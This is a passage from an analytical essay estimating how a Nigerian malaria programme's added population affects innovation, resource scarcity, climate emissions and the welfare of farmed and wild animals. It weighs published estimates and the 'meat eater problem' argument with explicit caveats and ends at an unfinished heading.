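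## Estimating what a larger population does to ideas, resources and climate

The people a programme adds to Nigeria's population also affect people in other countries. Someone who develops a better seed helps farmers on every continent, but the fuel that person burns warms the whole planet. For decades, one group of researchers studied the benefits of new ideas while another studied the harm from emissions.

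### Why more people can mean more ideas

A larger population contains more people who might discover something useful, such as how to make a malaria drug, and everyone can use what they discover. Economists call such knowledge non-rival because one person's use of it leaves no less for others, unlike a field, which has to be divided among the people who share it. A larger population also contains more customers, which makes a company more likely to spend the fixed sum needed to develop a drug.

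Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that the idea that more people produce more ideas fits most of human history, because the world's population grew faster the larger it already was. A large population alone probably wasn't enough. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026), a study of prehistoric South America, stresses the number of people who exchange ideas, which depends on how much they travel and whom they know as well as on population size.

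Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, use an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of productivity = α × L^λ × A^(−β)

L is the number of workers and A is the level of productivity. α reflects the share of workers who look for new ideas and how good they are at it. If λ is 1, twice as many workers find ideas twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, the increase is smaller because workers partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how much harder ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones.

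For productivity to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. So in the long run:

productivity growth = (λ ÷ β) × population growth

Budolfson and colleagues set λ at 1 and β at 3.1, based on studies of how much research it takes to raise productivity. A population that is permanently 1% larger then ends up about 0.32% more productive, or 0.22% with a more pessimistic β of 4.5. The equation also implies that growth fades if the population stops growing. Other versions are less pessimistic. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), productivity can outpace a shrinking population if research is effective enough, and under some assumptions faster population growth slows productivity down.

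A larger population also has to share natural resources among more people, which offsets some of this gain. Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility are Overstated*, measures this effect by the share of the world's income that goes to the owners of land, minerals and other resources. That share has been only 2.5% to 7.5% over the past fifty years. It would be much higher if farmland were so scarce that people were close to starving, because they would spend nearly everything on food and most of that money would go to landowners. Kuruc estimates that a population 1% smaller would have incomes about 0.05% higher. That is less than a sixth of the gain from ideas, and Eden and Kuruc (2023), who put both effects into one model, find that a larger population raises income per head in the long run.

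But the income share counts only resources that somebody owns and charges for, so it leaves out a fishery open to everyone, a falling water table or the atmosphere. Kuruc also warns against applying the result to a population much larger than today's.

### What a child saved in Nigeria would add

The 0.32% figure is for an average member of the world's population. At that rate, each added person-year eventually gives other people about 0.46 units of value through ideas and takes away 0.07 by making resources scarcer. The programme adds 3,250 person-years before counting descendants, so the total gain is 1,500 units and the total loss is about 230. This loss overlaps with the land costs in the previous section, so subtracting both would count some of the same harm twice.

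A child from a village in northern Nigeria will probably contribute much less to new ideas than the average person. The country has few research jobs, and many children there never finish school. If survivors use as many resources as the average person, they need to contribute about 16% as much to new ideas for the effects on ideas and resources to cancel.

It is hard to say whether people saved in poor countries would contribute as much to productivity as the average person. Budolfson and colleagues include learning by doing, the small improvements people make while working, which doesn't require a laboratory. They also try a version in which productivity depends on total output instead of the number of workers. In that version, someone who produces a tenth as much as the average person contributes a tenth as much, or 0.05 units a year. That person also uses fewer resources than average,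 so the net effect could be slightly positive or slightly negative.

The survivors will do most of their work between about 2045 and 2090, when Nigeria may have far more universities and a larger share of the world's young adults. That is a reason to expect more ideas from them than from Nigerian workers today. But schooling children who are already alive looks like a more direct way to get more ideas. A fair estimate of the malaria programme's benefit from new ideas is a few hundred units at most, decades from now, and zero is also defensible.

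### The emissions of fifty more Nigerians

The average Nigerian emitted 0.58 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to Destatis, Germany's statistics office. The average American emitted 13.59. If the programme adds 50 people who each live another 65 years and emit as much as Nigerians do now:

50 × 65 × 0.58 = 1,885 tonnes

*The mortality cost of carbon* (Bressler, 2021) centrally estimates that, through changes in temperature, every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 will cause one death by 2100 if the world is by then 4.1°C warmer than before industrialisation. At that rate, the fifty people would cause about 0.4 deaths in total. If the world limits warming to 2.4°C, the estimate falls to one death for every 9,318 tonnes, because each extra bit of heat is less deadly in a cooler world.

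*Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (Bressler, 2025) uses a newer model that covers 184 countries and counts deaths up to 2300. It estimates one death per 7,309 tonnes if people become less vulnerable to heat as they get richer, and one per 2,542 tonnes if they don't. About 83% of the deaths are in low- and lower-middle-income countries, so the victims are often as poor as the people the programme saves.

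The 1,885-tonne estimate is weak because it assumes that Nigerians will go on emitting so little. The *2025 report* from EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, shows that Viet Nam's carbon dioxide emissions rose 21-fold between 1990 and 2024. Nigeria's rose by 76% while its population more than doubled, so the average Nigerian now emits less than in 1990. Either country's record could be the better guide to Nigeria's emissions over the next sixty-five years.

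Carbon dioxide is also only part of Nigeria's greenhouse gas emissions. Climate Change Tracker estimates that the total for 2025 has the same warming effect as about 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. Nearly half of that is methane. Some of the methane probably comes from oil and gas production, which wouldn't increase just because more children survived.

The table gives the expected deaths from the fifty people's emissions on four paths.

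| Yearly emissions per person | Total tonnes | One death per 7,309 tonnes | One death per 4,434 tonnes | One death per 2,542 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide stays at 0.58 tonnes | 1,900 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| All greenhouse gases stay at 1.5 tonnes | 4,900 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Carbon dioxide rises steadily to Viet Nam's 4.23 tonnes | 7,800 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Carbon dioxide rises steadily to China's 9.13 tonnes | 15,800 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 |

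Even the worst of these figures is small compared with the hundred deaths averted. It would double to about twelve if no parents had a replacement child. The figures simplify by treating a tonne emitted in 2080 like one emitted now.

The 2021 estimate counts deaths caused directly by temperature, but not those from storms, floods, failed crops, disease or war, according to State of the Planet, Columbia University's climate news site. Its range is wide, from one death per 1,475 tonnes to a small net saving of lives. Even so, the fifty people would cause a hundred deaths only if the harm per tonne were sixteen times the highest figure in the table.

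### What the emissions cost in money

Monetary estimates of climate damage can cover crops, energy and coastal flooding as well as deaths, and they vary widely. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* estimates the cost of deaths alone at $36.60 a tonne of CO2 under high emissions. Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024) estimates a total cost of more than $1,200 a tonne. A study reported by Nature Asia estimates that a tonne emitted in 1990 had caused $180 of damage by 2020 and will cause another $1,840 by 2100.

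Part of the variation comes from how economists value poor people's lives. Bressler shows this by keeping the deaths and other damage the same and changing only the values. The US Environmental Protection Agency values lives in proportion to national income, which gives $237 a tonne. Valuing every life at the world average gives $380. Weighting all losses by how much they matter to people at different incomes gives $3,567.

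At $237 a tonne, the 1,885 tonnes have a climate cost of about $450,000, slightly more than the $400,000 the programme spends to save the hundred children. But the children's lives are worth far more than the programme costs. Since the agency values lives by what people would pay, the climate cost should be compared with what poor people would pay. IDinsight's respondents valued averting a young child's death at $38,000 to $115,000, or $3.8 million to $11.5 million for the hundred. The climate cost is then between 4% and 12% of the benefit.

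If emissions rise towards Viet Nam's level, the climate damage increases to between 16% and 49% of the benefit, and at $1,200 a tonne it could exceed the benefit. That result depends on counting a dollar lost in Germany the same as a dollar lost in Nigeria, while valuing a Nigerian child's life at what a poor family could afford to pay. GiveWell's units instead measure losses relative to a person's consumption.

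The income-weighted figure fits them better. It implies that one tonne does as much harm as taking $3,567 from an average American, a loss of about 0.08 units for someone with $65,000 a year. At that rate, the fifty people's emissions do about 150 units of harm if they emit as little as Nigerians do now, 640 on the Viet Nam path and 1,300 on the China path. These harms are between 1% and 10% of the programme's 12,700 units.

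The survivors' descendants could add much more. On the gradual fertility path, the programme adds about 12,000 person-years within a century. If emissions per person in all of those years matched Viet Nam's current level, the climate damage would be about 4,100 units. At China's current level it would be 8,900, which would put the programme below GiveWell's funding bar for anyone who gives the descendants' own lives no weight. The China figure assumes that people will still burn fuel at today's Chinese rate in the 2110s.

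### A shrinking world compared with a stable one

Budolfson and colleagues think that assumption is the main mistake in the usual argument for a smaller population. They start with a simple formula:

all emissions ever = past emissions + this year's emissions ÷ (d − g)

Here d is the rate at which emissions per person fall each year, and g is the rate of population growth. If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions will total fifty times this year's, about as much as humanity has emitted so far. If the population immediately stopped shrinking, total past and future emissions would rise by only about 5%. The effect is small because births change the population slowly, and by the time there are many more people, each of them emits much less.

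They then compare two futures in a full model of the climate and the economy. In one, the world's population shrinks as demographers expect. In the other, every country with a birth rate below replacement immediately returns to replacement, and the population settles at about 13.5 billion. By 2200 the second future has 90% more people, but warming of 4.25°C instead of 4.17°C. Even on a far worse emissions path, the gap is only about half a degree, 6.36°C against 5.89°C.

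Productivity differs more, and is about 3% higher in the larger population by 2100 and more than 10% higher by 2200. People are poorer for the first few decades, while the extra children grow up, but eventually richer. This held in all 192 versions of the model that Budolfson and colleagues tried, including ones with much more severe climate damage.

Earlier studies found larger climate benefits from lower fertility. Casey and Galor, for example, estimated that lower fertility could cut yearly emissions by 35% by 2100. Budolfson and colleagues accept that this may be right, but warming depends on total emissions over the centuries, most of which will have been released by 2100. They argue that some other studies let the population change unrealistically fast.

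A larger population might even lead to a cooler climate. If people learn to remove carbon dioxide from the air cheaply, the cost of cleaning up past emissions won't depend on population size, so more people can share it. Kuruc makes the same point about sea walls, and adds that an ageing electorate may care less about the distant future. Kuruc says these arguments are more speculative, and they depend on governments choosing to spend the money.

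The comparison is less reassuring for the malaria programme than it looks. The extra births in the larger world are mostly in countries such as China, and the population of sub-Saharan Africa hardly differs between the two futures until 2100. The model also doesn't specify where ideas come from, so it can't be used to estimate what more Nigerians would contribute. The hundred children are already alive and will be adults in the 2040s, when the world will probably still be emitting a lot of greenhouse gas, so the argument from slow population change applies much better to their grandchildren than to them.

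### Whether the world has too many people

Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that the world should want its population to level off instead of shrinking for generations, and that good rules protect the environment better than a smaller population does. Spears has pointed to China, which reduced its air pollution while its population grew. In an NPR interview republished by WUSF (2025), the host noted that China's carbon emissions are still rising and that its factories contaminate drinking water. Spears called the country "a story in progress", which seems fair. A government has good reason to reduce air pollution because it harms the country's own people, but most of the harm from carbon emissions falls on people in other countries.

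Besides their environmental argument, Geruso and Spears regret, in their earlier chapter, the many good lives that would never be lived if the population kept shrinking. This part of their case won't persuade anyone who gives no weight to people who are never born.

Truthdig's *What Lower Fertility Rates Mean for Climate Change* argues that humanity has already overshot what the Earth can sustain, and that a smaller population could cut its demands with less sacrifice by each person and leave more room for wild nature. The point about sacrifice is sound. If a sea can supply only so many fish a year, each person's share is larger when there are fewer people, as Kuruc concedes. Income per head also leaves out forests and wild species that nobody pays for. But overshoot at today's level of consumption doesn't show how many people could live well with cleaner energy and better farming.

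The Overpopulation Project's *A shrinking population might actually be a good thing* objects to the economics. It argues that productivity matters more than the number of workers, since half of Americans farmed to feed 38 million people in 1870 and fewer than 2% now feed 340 million. That is true, but people had to invent the tractors, fertilisers and seeds. If Jones is right, productivity rose partly because so many people were looking for improvements.

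In a 2019 article on climate change and optimum population, Hilary Greaves questions whether the number of people alive at any one time is the right thing to look at, because warming depends mainly on total emissions over time. If a smaller population lasts longer, the same number of people may eventually live and emit the same amount. A smaller population then helps only if it reduces total emissions, or if slower warming is much less harmful than fast warming. Having fewer people alive at once doesn't guarantee either, but both are possible, since a population that shrinks now may leave more time to develop clean energy.

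The optimum population also depends on what one wants to maximise. On the total view, a population is too large when one more person would do more harm to others than the good in their own life. Under GiveWell's weights, a year of life is worth about 2.3 units. The highest income loss based on actual estimates in the previous section was 1.1 units a year, and the China path adds about 0.4 for climate. Together these come to about 1.5 units, so Nigeria isn't overpopulated on these figures, even with no credit for ideas, though it would be if a year of life were worth only half as much.

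A country can also be too crowded even if the world is not, because crowded schools and scarce farmland harm people nearby, while a new idea can benefit people anywhere. For example, a family in Katsina with too little land could reasonably want fewer neighbours and more scientists elsewhere.

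## Estimating the effect on farmed and wild animals

The fifty or so people the Nigerian programme adds to the population will eat chicken, fish and beef, and farmers will raise more animals to feed them. If those animals suffer enough, their suffering could reduce or outweigh the good of saving the children. This worry, called the meat-eating problem, also applies to programmes that raise incomes, because people buy more meat as they get richer. *Meat-eating problem*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces it to a 2009 post on another forum, Felicifia, by Jesper Östman, who called it the "poor meat eater problem".

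The harm is the product of four numbers:

harm = person-years added × animals alive per person × welfare range × badness of a year

The second number is how many animals farmers keep at any one time to feed one person. The welfare range is an estimate of how intense an animal's best and worst experiences can get, relative to a human's. The last number is how bad an average year of the animal's life is, measured on that animal's own scale. A value of 1 means the year is as bad as a nearly perfect year would be good. If the animals have good lives, the number is negative, and feeding more people benefits animals.

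With a replacement ratio of 0.5, the programme adds about 3,250 person-years before counting descendants. With a ratio of 1, there would be hardly any extra farm animals.

### The animals that feed one Nigerian

Nigeria has about 180 million chickens, roughly one per person, according to *Livestock production systems spotlight*, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization prepared with Nigerian ministries. About 46% are village birds that scavenge for food. Another 32% belong to family farms that provide some feed and housing, and 21% live on commercial farms. So 3,250 extra person-years mean about 3,250 chicken-years, about 700 of them on commercial farms.

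The people the programme saves will mostly live in the north, where, according to the ministries' figures, 60% of chickens are in villages and only 10% are on commercial farms. Those shares are identical in every northern state, from Borno to Kwara, so the ministries evidently applied a regional estimate rather than counting birds. Nigeria also imports a small share of its poultry products. IFPRI's *Growth and transformation of chicken eggs value chains in Nigeria* (2017) finds that Nigerian farms supply about 85% of the poultry products the country consumes.

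Nigerian fish farms produced 259,106 tonnes in 2022, according to the trade publication Aquafeed, and more than half of that was African catfish. That is about 1.2 kg per person, or roughly one fish a year. Nigerians eat far more fish than that. FAO's *GLOBEFISH Market Profile* (2022) gives 9.1 kg per person for 2019, and NAN's *Nigeria, largest aquaculture producer in sub-saharan Africa* gives a newer figure of 11.3 kg. Much of the rest is wild fish. It is hard to say whether catching a wild fish adds suffering, because doing so shortens an existing life rather than creating a new one and also affects whatever that fish would have eaten.

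Cattle numbers are much less certain. FAO counts 18.2 million, about one for every ten people, while Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, gives 54.8 million, nearly one for every four. The two figures are less than a decade apart, and herds can't have tripled in that time. ILRI's *Nigeria LMP aligning science strategy and political will* reports that the livestock minister blames the uncertainty on the lack of a recent census, cattle rustling, and animals that cross the border for fattening and slaughter.

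Based on those two counts, the programme would add between 330 and 760 cattle-years. Herders raise about 82% of Nigerian cattle on open pasture, and intensive farms keep only 1%. If cows on pasture have good lives, they count slightly in the programme's favour. If a year of a cow's life is half as good as a healthy human year, or bad by the same amount, the effect is between 400 and 900 units of value in either direction. However, grazing land is limited, so extra demand may mostly raise the price of beef and lead other people to eat less of it. Vanguard also reports 139 million goats and 65 million sheep, so the programme could add another 2,800 animal-years. The best-known estimates for Nigeria don't include any of these animals.

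### From one day of suffering to 190

In an early estimate from 2015, Kyle Bogosian found that each extra $1,000 of yearly income for a fairly poor person might cause between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, according to the EA Forum entry. The entry warns readers not to take this literally, and the bounds include a tenfold margin for error in each direction.

An extra $1,000 a year is worth about 1.2 units to someone living on $2.15 a day. A later estimate by Vasco Grilo, who has done many of the calculations on this subject, implies that a year of a factory-farmed chicken's life does about 1.7 units of harm. If all the animal suffering caused by the extra income were that severe, 190 days of it would cancel three quarters of the gain in income, and one day would cancel less than 1%. Higher adult incomes among the treated children add at least 4,200 units to the Nigerian programme's benefits.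 At those rates, the harm from the extra meat they buy could be anywhere from under 20 units to about 3,200.

Bogosian had also left out fish after misreading a study of how diets change with income, and corrected this in 2019 in *kbog did an oopsie! (new meat eater problem numbers)*, posted under the name kbog. People in African countries eat about 0.79 kg more fish a year for each extra $1,000 of income per head, and Bogosian assumed 0.6 kg of this comes from farms. With fish included, the harm from an extra $1,000 equals a loss of 2 points for a year on a welfare scale from −100 to 100. Bogosian concluded that the direct effects of economic growth in general could be good or bad, but made an exception for lifting people out of serious poverty, where money does the most good. According to a note on the post, a newer model has replaced these numbers too.

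### How a 9% reduction became a net harm

Grilo (2023), in *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?*, estimated how much poultry reduces the value of saving a life in 14 countries where GiveWell's top charities work:

reduction = welfare range × badness of a year × (poultry production per person ÷ world average)^1.5

Grilo took a welfare range of 0.332 for chickens from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares animals' capacities for suffering. For the badness of a year, Grilo used 1.42, the value for chickens on farms that have adopted welfare reforms. The exponent of 1.5 is based on a guess that chickens live better where farmers produce fewer of them. Nigeria produces 6.7% as much poultry per person as the world average, so the reduction there is 0.332 × 1.42 × 0.067^1.5, or 0.8%. The average for the 14 countries is 2.7%. Grilo attributed about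 31% of farmed animals' suffering worldwide to chickens, so scaled 2.7% up to 8.7% to cover the other species.

In December 2024, Grilo's *GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* estimated the harm to farmed animals at 2.31 times the direct benefit of a year of human life in Nigeria. The ratio was 5.17 in India, 34.6 in China and 15.5 for the world. By then, GiveWell had made $1.09 billion in grants affecting people in those three countries.

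The table applies the 2024 figures for Nigeria to the malaria programme, at 2.3 units for a year of healthy life.

| Animals | Number per person | Animal-years added | Harm per animal-year, in healthy human years | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry | 1.12 | 3,640 | 0.754 | 6,300 units |
| Farmed fish | 1.08 | 3,510 | 0.165 | 1,300 units |
| Farmed shrimp | 4.08 | 13,260 | 0.265 | 8,100 units |

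The total is 15,700 units, more than the 12,700 from the averted deaths. The programme would then do net harm, though less than the ratio of 2.31 suggests, because half of what the survivors eat replaces food their unborn siblings would have eaten.

Grilo's estimate of the harm to poultry in Nigeria rose from 0.8% of the benefit in 2023 to 93% in 2024. Most of the increase came from counting live birds instead of using the amount of poultry produced. The 2023 formula had no term for the number of birds, so it in effect assumed a world average of one bird per person, when the actual figure is about 3.5. Village hens are also small and grow slowly, so Nigeria has nearly a third as many birds per person as the world average but only a fifteenth as much production per person.

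In the 2024 estimate, Grilo also dropped the assumption that chickens live better where production is low, and treated every Nigerian bird as a conventional broiler, a fast-growing chicken in a crowded shed. This estimate is therefore more accurate than the earlier one about the number of birds, but less accurate about their living conditions.

The estimate for shrimp, which make up half of the 2024 total, is the weakest part. Grilo had no figure for how many of the shrimp eaten in Nigeria come from farms, so he applied the worldwide share. But Nigerian fish farms raise mainly catfish and tilapia, and much of the shrimp probably comes from the sea. The calculation also multiplies the number of shrimp eaten in a year by the harm of a whole year of life, although farmed shrimp usually live only a few months. Without shrimp, the ratio for Nigeria falls from 2.31 to 1.12, and the harm from the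 malaria programme falls to about 7,600 units. The programme is then worth 5,100 units, about four times the cash benchmark but below GiveWell's funding bar of 7,200.

### How much a chicken can suffer

Rethink Priorities gives wide ranges around its medians. For chickens, the 5th percentile is 0.002 and the 95th is 0.869. Some people prefer to scale harm by the number of neurons, and a chicken has about 0.26% as many as a human. The next table shows how each choice of weight changes the estimate of 6,300 units of harm to poultry, assuming as before that every bird is a conventional broiler.

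| Basis for the welfare range | Chicken's range | Harm to poultry |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 95th percentile | 0.869 | 16,500 units |
| Rethink Priorities, median | 0.332 | 6,300 units |
| Square root of the share of neurons | 0.051 | 960 units |
| Share of neurons | 0.0026 | 50 units |
| Rethink Priorities, 5th percentile | 0.002 | 40 units |

The choice of row affects the result more than anything known about Nigerian farming. In the top row, the harm to poultry alone is enough to make the programme's net effect negative. In the last two rows, the effect on chickens is negligible.

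Adam Shriver, who reviewed the question for Rethink Priorities, found no good evidence that neuron counts alone predict how much an animal can feel. Bob Fischer, who led the project, advises people to ignore their prior hunches about animals' welfare ranges, because they are probably biased and may not be about welfare ranges. Both points seem fair, but they don't show that the estimate of 0.332 is right. Nobody can check a welfare range against a measurement, because no one has felt both a chicken's pain and a human's.

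Rethink Priorities has since replaced its early estimates with new ones, published in a book, that combine several models. Grilo has moved further from the early estimates and now prefers weights proportional to the number of neurons. With those weights, the estimated harm to chickens that made saving lives in Nigeria look doubtful in 2024 nearly disappears.

The welfare range also doesn't measure whether a chicken's life is good or bad. Grilo estimated that from data on how long broilers spend in each of four grades of pain, assuming that "disabling" pain is 100 times as bad as "hurtful" pain. Julian Jamison pointed out that if it is only 10 times as bad, the same calculation implies that conventional broilers have good lives. That is hard to believe, since the birds often can't walk properly by the time farmers slaughter them. But it shows how much the answer depends on guesses about the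 intensity of pain.

### Village flocks and factory farms

According to FAO, village chickens live in flocks of mixed ages, look for their own food and water over a wide area, and often roost in trees. They have little protection from weather, predators or disease, and Newcastle disease, a viral infection that kills many chickens, is very common. *Improving poultry production in Nigeria*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says owners generally shut the birds in at night to protect them from predators and thieves.

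A village hen can walk, forage and raise chicks, which a broiler in a shed can't do properly. But she may starve or die slowly of an untreated infection. Grilo guessed in 2023 that chickens have good lives where production is low. In a reply on the same forum, Bogosian, posting as kbog, thought traditional farming wasn't clearly better than factory farming. Neither based their view on measurements of the birds' welfare.

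Suppose that village birds have neutral lives, birds on small family farms suffer half as much as broilers, and commercial birds suffer as much as broilers. With the northern mix of flocks and Rethink Priorities' median, the harm to poultry falls from 6,300 units to 1,600. After subtracting this and 1,300 units of harm to fish, the programme is worth about 9,800 units, well above GiveWell's bar. If a year of a village bird's life is instead at least 42% as good as a year of a broiler's life is bad, there is no net harm to poultry.

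The fish figure is also a guess, because Grilo had no estimate of how bad life is for a farmed fish and used the estimate for broiler chickens instead. A catfish in a crowded pond may suffer more or less than a broiler.

The estimated effect also varies by country. In Grilo's 2023 estimates, poultry reduces the value of saving a life by 0.03% in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 0.5% in Niger and 7.9% in Togo. The reduction is largest in South Sudan, at 8%, because the data imply that it produces more poultry per person than any of the other countries. That seems unlikely for one of the poorest countries in the world, and is a reason not to rank countries by these estimates, for example to choose between otherwise equal programmes in Niger and Togo.

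The people whom malaria programmes reach are usually poorer than their neighbours and eat less meat, which reduces the harm to animals from saving their lives. Grilo accepts this but doubts that it changes the overall balance much, because poorer people also rate their lives lower, so the benefit to them may shrink too. This argument assumes that life satisfaction measures the value of a life. GiveWell's weights don't fall with income, so for anyone who uses them, eating less meat reduces the harm to animals without reducing the estimated benefit of saving a life.

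### What the survivors will eat by 2090

Nigeria now has about 0.2 factory-farmed birds per person, but a one-year-old saved today may live until about 2090, so current diets are a poor guide to most of what that child will eat. Using Rethink Priorities' median estimate, and assuming conditions like those of today's conventional broilers, each factory-farmed bird per person adds about 5,600 units of harm over the programme's 3,250 person-years. An average of one such bird per person over the survivors' lives would lower the programme's cost-effectiveness to GiveWell's bar, even if no other animal suffered. At an average of about 2.25 birds, the programme would do net harm.

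Recent growth makes such an increase look possible. IFPRI found that feed use in Nigeria rose from 300,000 to 1.8 million tons in a decade, a sign that farmers were keeping more birds on bought feed. 3tres3's *Nigeria targets $74bn livestock industry growth by 2036* (May 2026) reported a government plan to more than double the livestock sector from $32 billion. But governments have announced similar plans before, and *Transforming Nigeria's Livestock Sector* (Njiraini, Chelang'a and colleagues, 2026) still uses an old phrase for the sector, a "sleeping giant".

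*Meat*, a chapter of the OECD and FAO's outlook for 2026 to 2035, forecasts that Africa will eat about 32% more meat by 2035. Nearly all of the increase comes from population growth, with little change in what each person eats. The OECD also expects low incomes to limit diets in the poorest countries, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa. Fish farming may grow faster. *Fish*, Premier Media's report on the previous year's outlook, reports a forecast that African aquaculture will grow more than 46% by 2034, led by Egypt and Nigeria.

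There is little evidence about the years after 2035. FAO's older study of Nigeria used a scenario for 2050 with 400 million people and an average income of about $10,000, over four times the level when the study was written. Incomes would have to grow very fast from now on to reach that. But the OECD expects poultry to supply about two thirds of the extra meat the world eats over the next decade, partly because large companies can expand production quickly, so when Nigerians do get richer, much of their extra meat will probably come from commercial chicken sheds.

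Those sheds could be much less cruel than today's. Grilo (2023) estimates that moving broilers from conventional to reformed farms makes their lives about four fifths less bad. The programme could then add about five such birds per person, instead of one, before its cost-effectiveness fell to GiveWell's bar. Grilo thinks chickens could have good lives within a few decades in countries that care about animals. Nigeria may not be among the first, but companies that operate across borders sometimes adopt one standard for all their suppliers.

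People may also switch to meat grown from cells or made from plants. Even if each year of a Nigerian's life did 2.31 times as much harm to animals as good to the person, a 65-year life would still do more good than harm if the person switched within 28 years. In Plant's calculation, the average American's diet takes five years of chicken life for each year of human life, and chickens are as unhappy as people are happy. Under those assumptions, a survivor who ate like the average American would need to switch within 13 years.

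### Insects, mites and worms

Feeding and housing people also takes land, and clearing land changes how many wild animals live on it. Grilo (2023), in *Finding bugs in GiveWell's top charities*, tried to count the effect on arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders:

effect per person = forest lost × fall in arthropods per hectare × welfare of one arthropod compared with a human

Nigeria lost 8.9 square metres of forest per person in 2015. In a later estimate, from 2023, Grilo assumes that cleared land has 280 million fewer arthropods per hectare than forest, so each person's share of the clearing reduces the number of arthropods by about 249,000. If an arthropod's average experience is 0.2% as intense as a human's, the effect on arthropods is about 500 times the effect on the person saved.

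It is unknown whether the effect on insects is good or bad. If most insects have bad lives, because most of them die soon after hatching, then having fewer of them is good, and saving a child in Nigeria does hundreds of times more good than estimates that leave out insects suggest. If their lives are good, the harm from having fewer of them is hundreds of times larger than the benefit to the child. Grilo at first leaned towards the view that their lives are bad, but became "essentially agnostic" after reading criticism of it.

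The size of the effect is hardly better known. When Grilo weighted arthropods by the logarithm of their neuron numbers, the effect in Nigeria was 167,000 times the benefit to humans. With weights proportional to neuron numbers it was 1.5 times the benefit, and with the square of the share of neurons it was seven millionths of the benefit. The land figures are also weak. Mali recorded no change in forest area in 2015, so its estimated effect is exactly zero, while the estimate for neighbouring Niger is hundreds of times the benefit to humans.

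Michael St. Jules pointed out in a comment on the post that much deforestation may supply buyers abroad or require capital that poor families don't have, so a saved child may cause far less deforestation than the national average per person. Most arthropods are also much smaller than the flies and silkworms used to estimate the welfare ranges. Grilo replied that even with 1% of the assumed deforestation, the range of possible effects would be enormous. That is true, but such a wide range is as much a reason to distrust the method as to worry about insects.

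*Cost-effectiveness accounting for soil nematodes, mites, and springtails* (Grilo, 2025) extended the count to even smaller animals. Nematodes are tiny worms, and there are about 4.4 × 10^20 of them in the world's topsoil. Grilo gave each one a welfare range of about seven millionths of a human's. By August 2025 he had added ants and termites, and estimated that GiveWell's top charities prevent 539 million years of soil-animal life per dollar, because farmland holds fewer of these animals than the land it replaces.

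Eight months after arguing that GiveWell's grants might be harmful because of their effect on farmed animals, Grilo recommended a fund that saves human lives. He reasoned that more people need more farmland, which reduces the number of soil animals, and he counted this as a benefit because he assumed that soil animals have bad lives. He estimated that the effect on soil animals was about 42 times the effect on humans with weights proportional to neurons, and 263 million times with weights close to Rethink Priorities'.

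Grilo has since become very unsure whether farmland has fewer nematodes than the land it replaces. The answer depends on which kinds of land farms would replace, and he had used an AI model to guess that. EA Forum's *Soil animals* reports that he now calls for research into how to help these animals before anyone changes land use for their sake. His calculations don't support a verdict for or against saving lives, but they show that an evaluator who counts every animal by its expected welfare may be unable to tell which programmes do good.

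### Plant's argument against a duty to rescue

Michael Plant, who also led the work on bed nets and therapy described earlier, gives the fullest moral argument in *The Meat Eater Problem* (2022). He argues that two common beliefs may be incompatible. Most people think that anyone who sees a stranger drowning in a shallow pond must pull them out if the only loss is a ruined suit. Many also think it wrong to eat meat from factory farms because of how much the animals suffer.

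The argument begins with a drowning dictator who would torture thousands of people if he survived. Nobody has to save him, because that would be worse than letting him drown. So the duty to rescue strangers depends on their survival doing more good than harm. American farms produce about 1.44 billion chicken-years of life annually, or about five for each American. If the average chicken is as unhappy as the average person is happy, each year of a typical American's life causes five times as much unhappiness as happiness, so rescuing a typical American would also be worse than letting them drown.

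Plant claims only that this is plausible enough for reasonable people to believe, and he finds the conclusion disturbing. It doesn't follow that anyone may kill meat eaters or close hospitals. Most moral views treat killing as worse than letting die, and someone worried about chickens has far better ways to help them. Plant thinks the argument is much weaker in poor countries, where people eat less meat, but he says harm to animals still makes saving lives there somewhat less valuable.

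The conclusion is hardest to avoid for people who believe in equal consideration, the principle that equal suffering matters equally whoever feels it. Someone who rejects the principle can give animals' wellbeing less weight. To avoid the conclusion in Plant's American case, they would have to discount it by more than 80%, and Plant knows of no living philosopher who defends such a large discount. For Nigeria, a discount of 57% is enough even on Grilo's 2024 figures, and 11% is enough if shrimp are excluded. A large discount is also hard to justify by animals' lower intelligence without giving less weight to the pain of people with severe cognitive disabilities.

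One could also argue that human lives contain goods other than happiness, such as friendship and knowledge. For saving an American's life to do more good than harm, these goods would have to be worth four times as much as happiness. They would need to add much less in Nigeria. Plant doubts that they are worth four times as much, and asks whether it would be worse for one person to lose all these other goods or for four people to lose all their happiness.

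Someone with a person-affecting view, which leaves the unborn out of the calculation, still can't ignore chickens that don't exist yet. The view's usual exception for terrible lives covers chickens too, so that person would count the harm if the chickens suffer but give no credit if they are happy.

### Who is responsible for what the survivors eat

A donor who pays for malaria medicine affects chickens only through other people's choices, such as what a survivor eats decades later and how farmers keep the birds. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that indirect effects like these should count for somewhat less. If a drug could save either five people or one surgeon who would go on to save a hundred others, she would not give those hundred their full weight.

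Plant replies that a small discount on the harm to animals, such as 10%, would rarely change the result. A larger discount would be hard to square with how donors count other effects. GiveWell credits malaria programmes with higher earnings years later, which depend on the choices of survivors and their employers, just as the harm to chickens depends on what survivors choose to eat. A donor who counts the earnings but not the harm needs a reason for treating them differently.

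Whether the donor is to blame for the chickens' suffering doesn't affect an estimate of how much good the programme does. The donor wants the child to survive and have a better life, and the suffering is a side effect that nobody wants. Many people also think it matters less to allow a harm than to cause one. These may be reasons not to blame the donor, but they don't make the suffering any smaller.

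### Whether the conclusion refutes its premises

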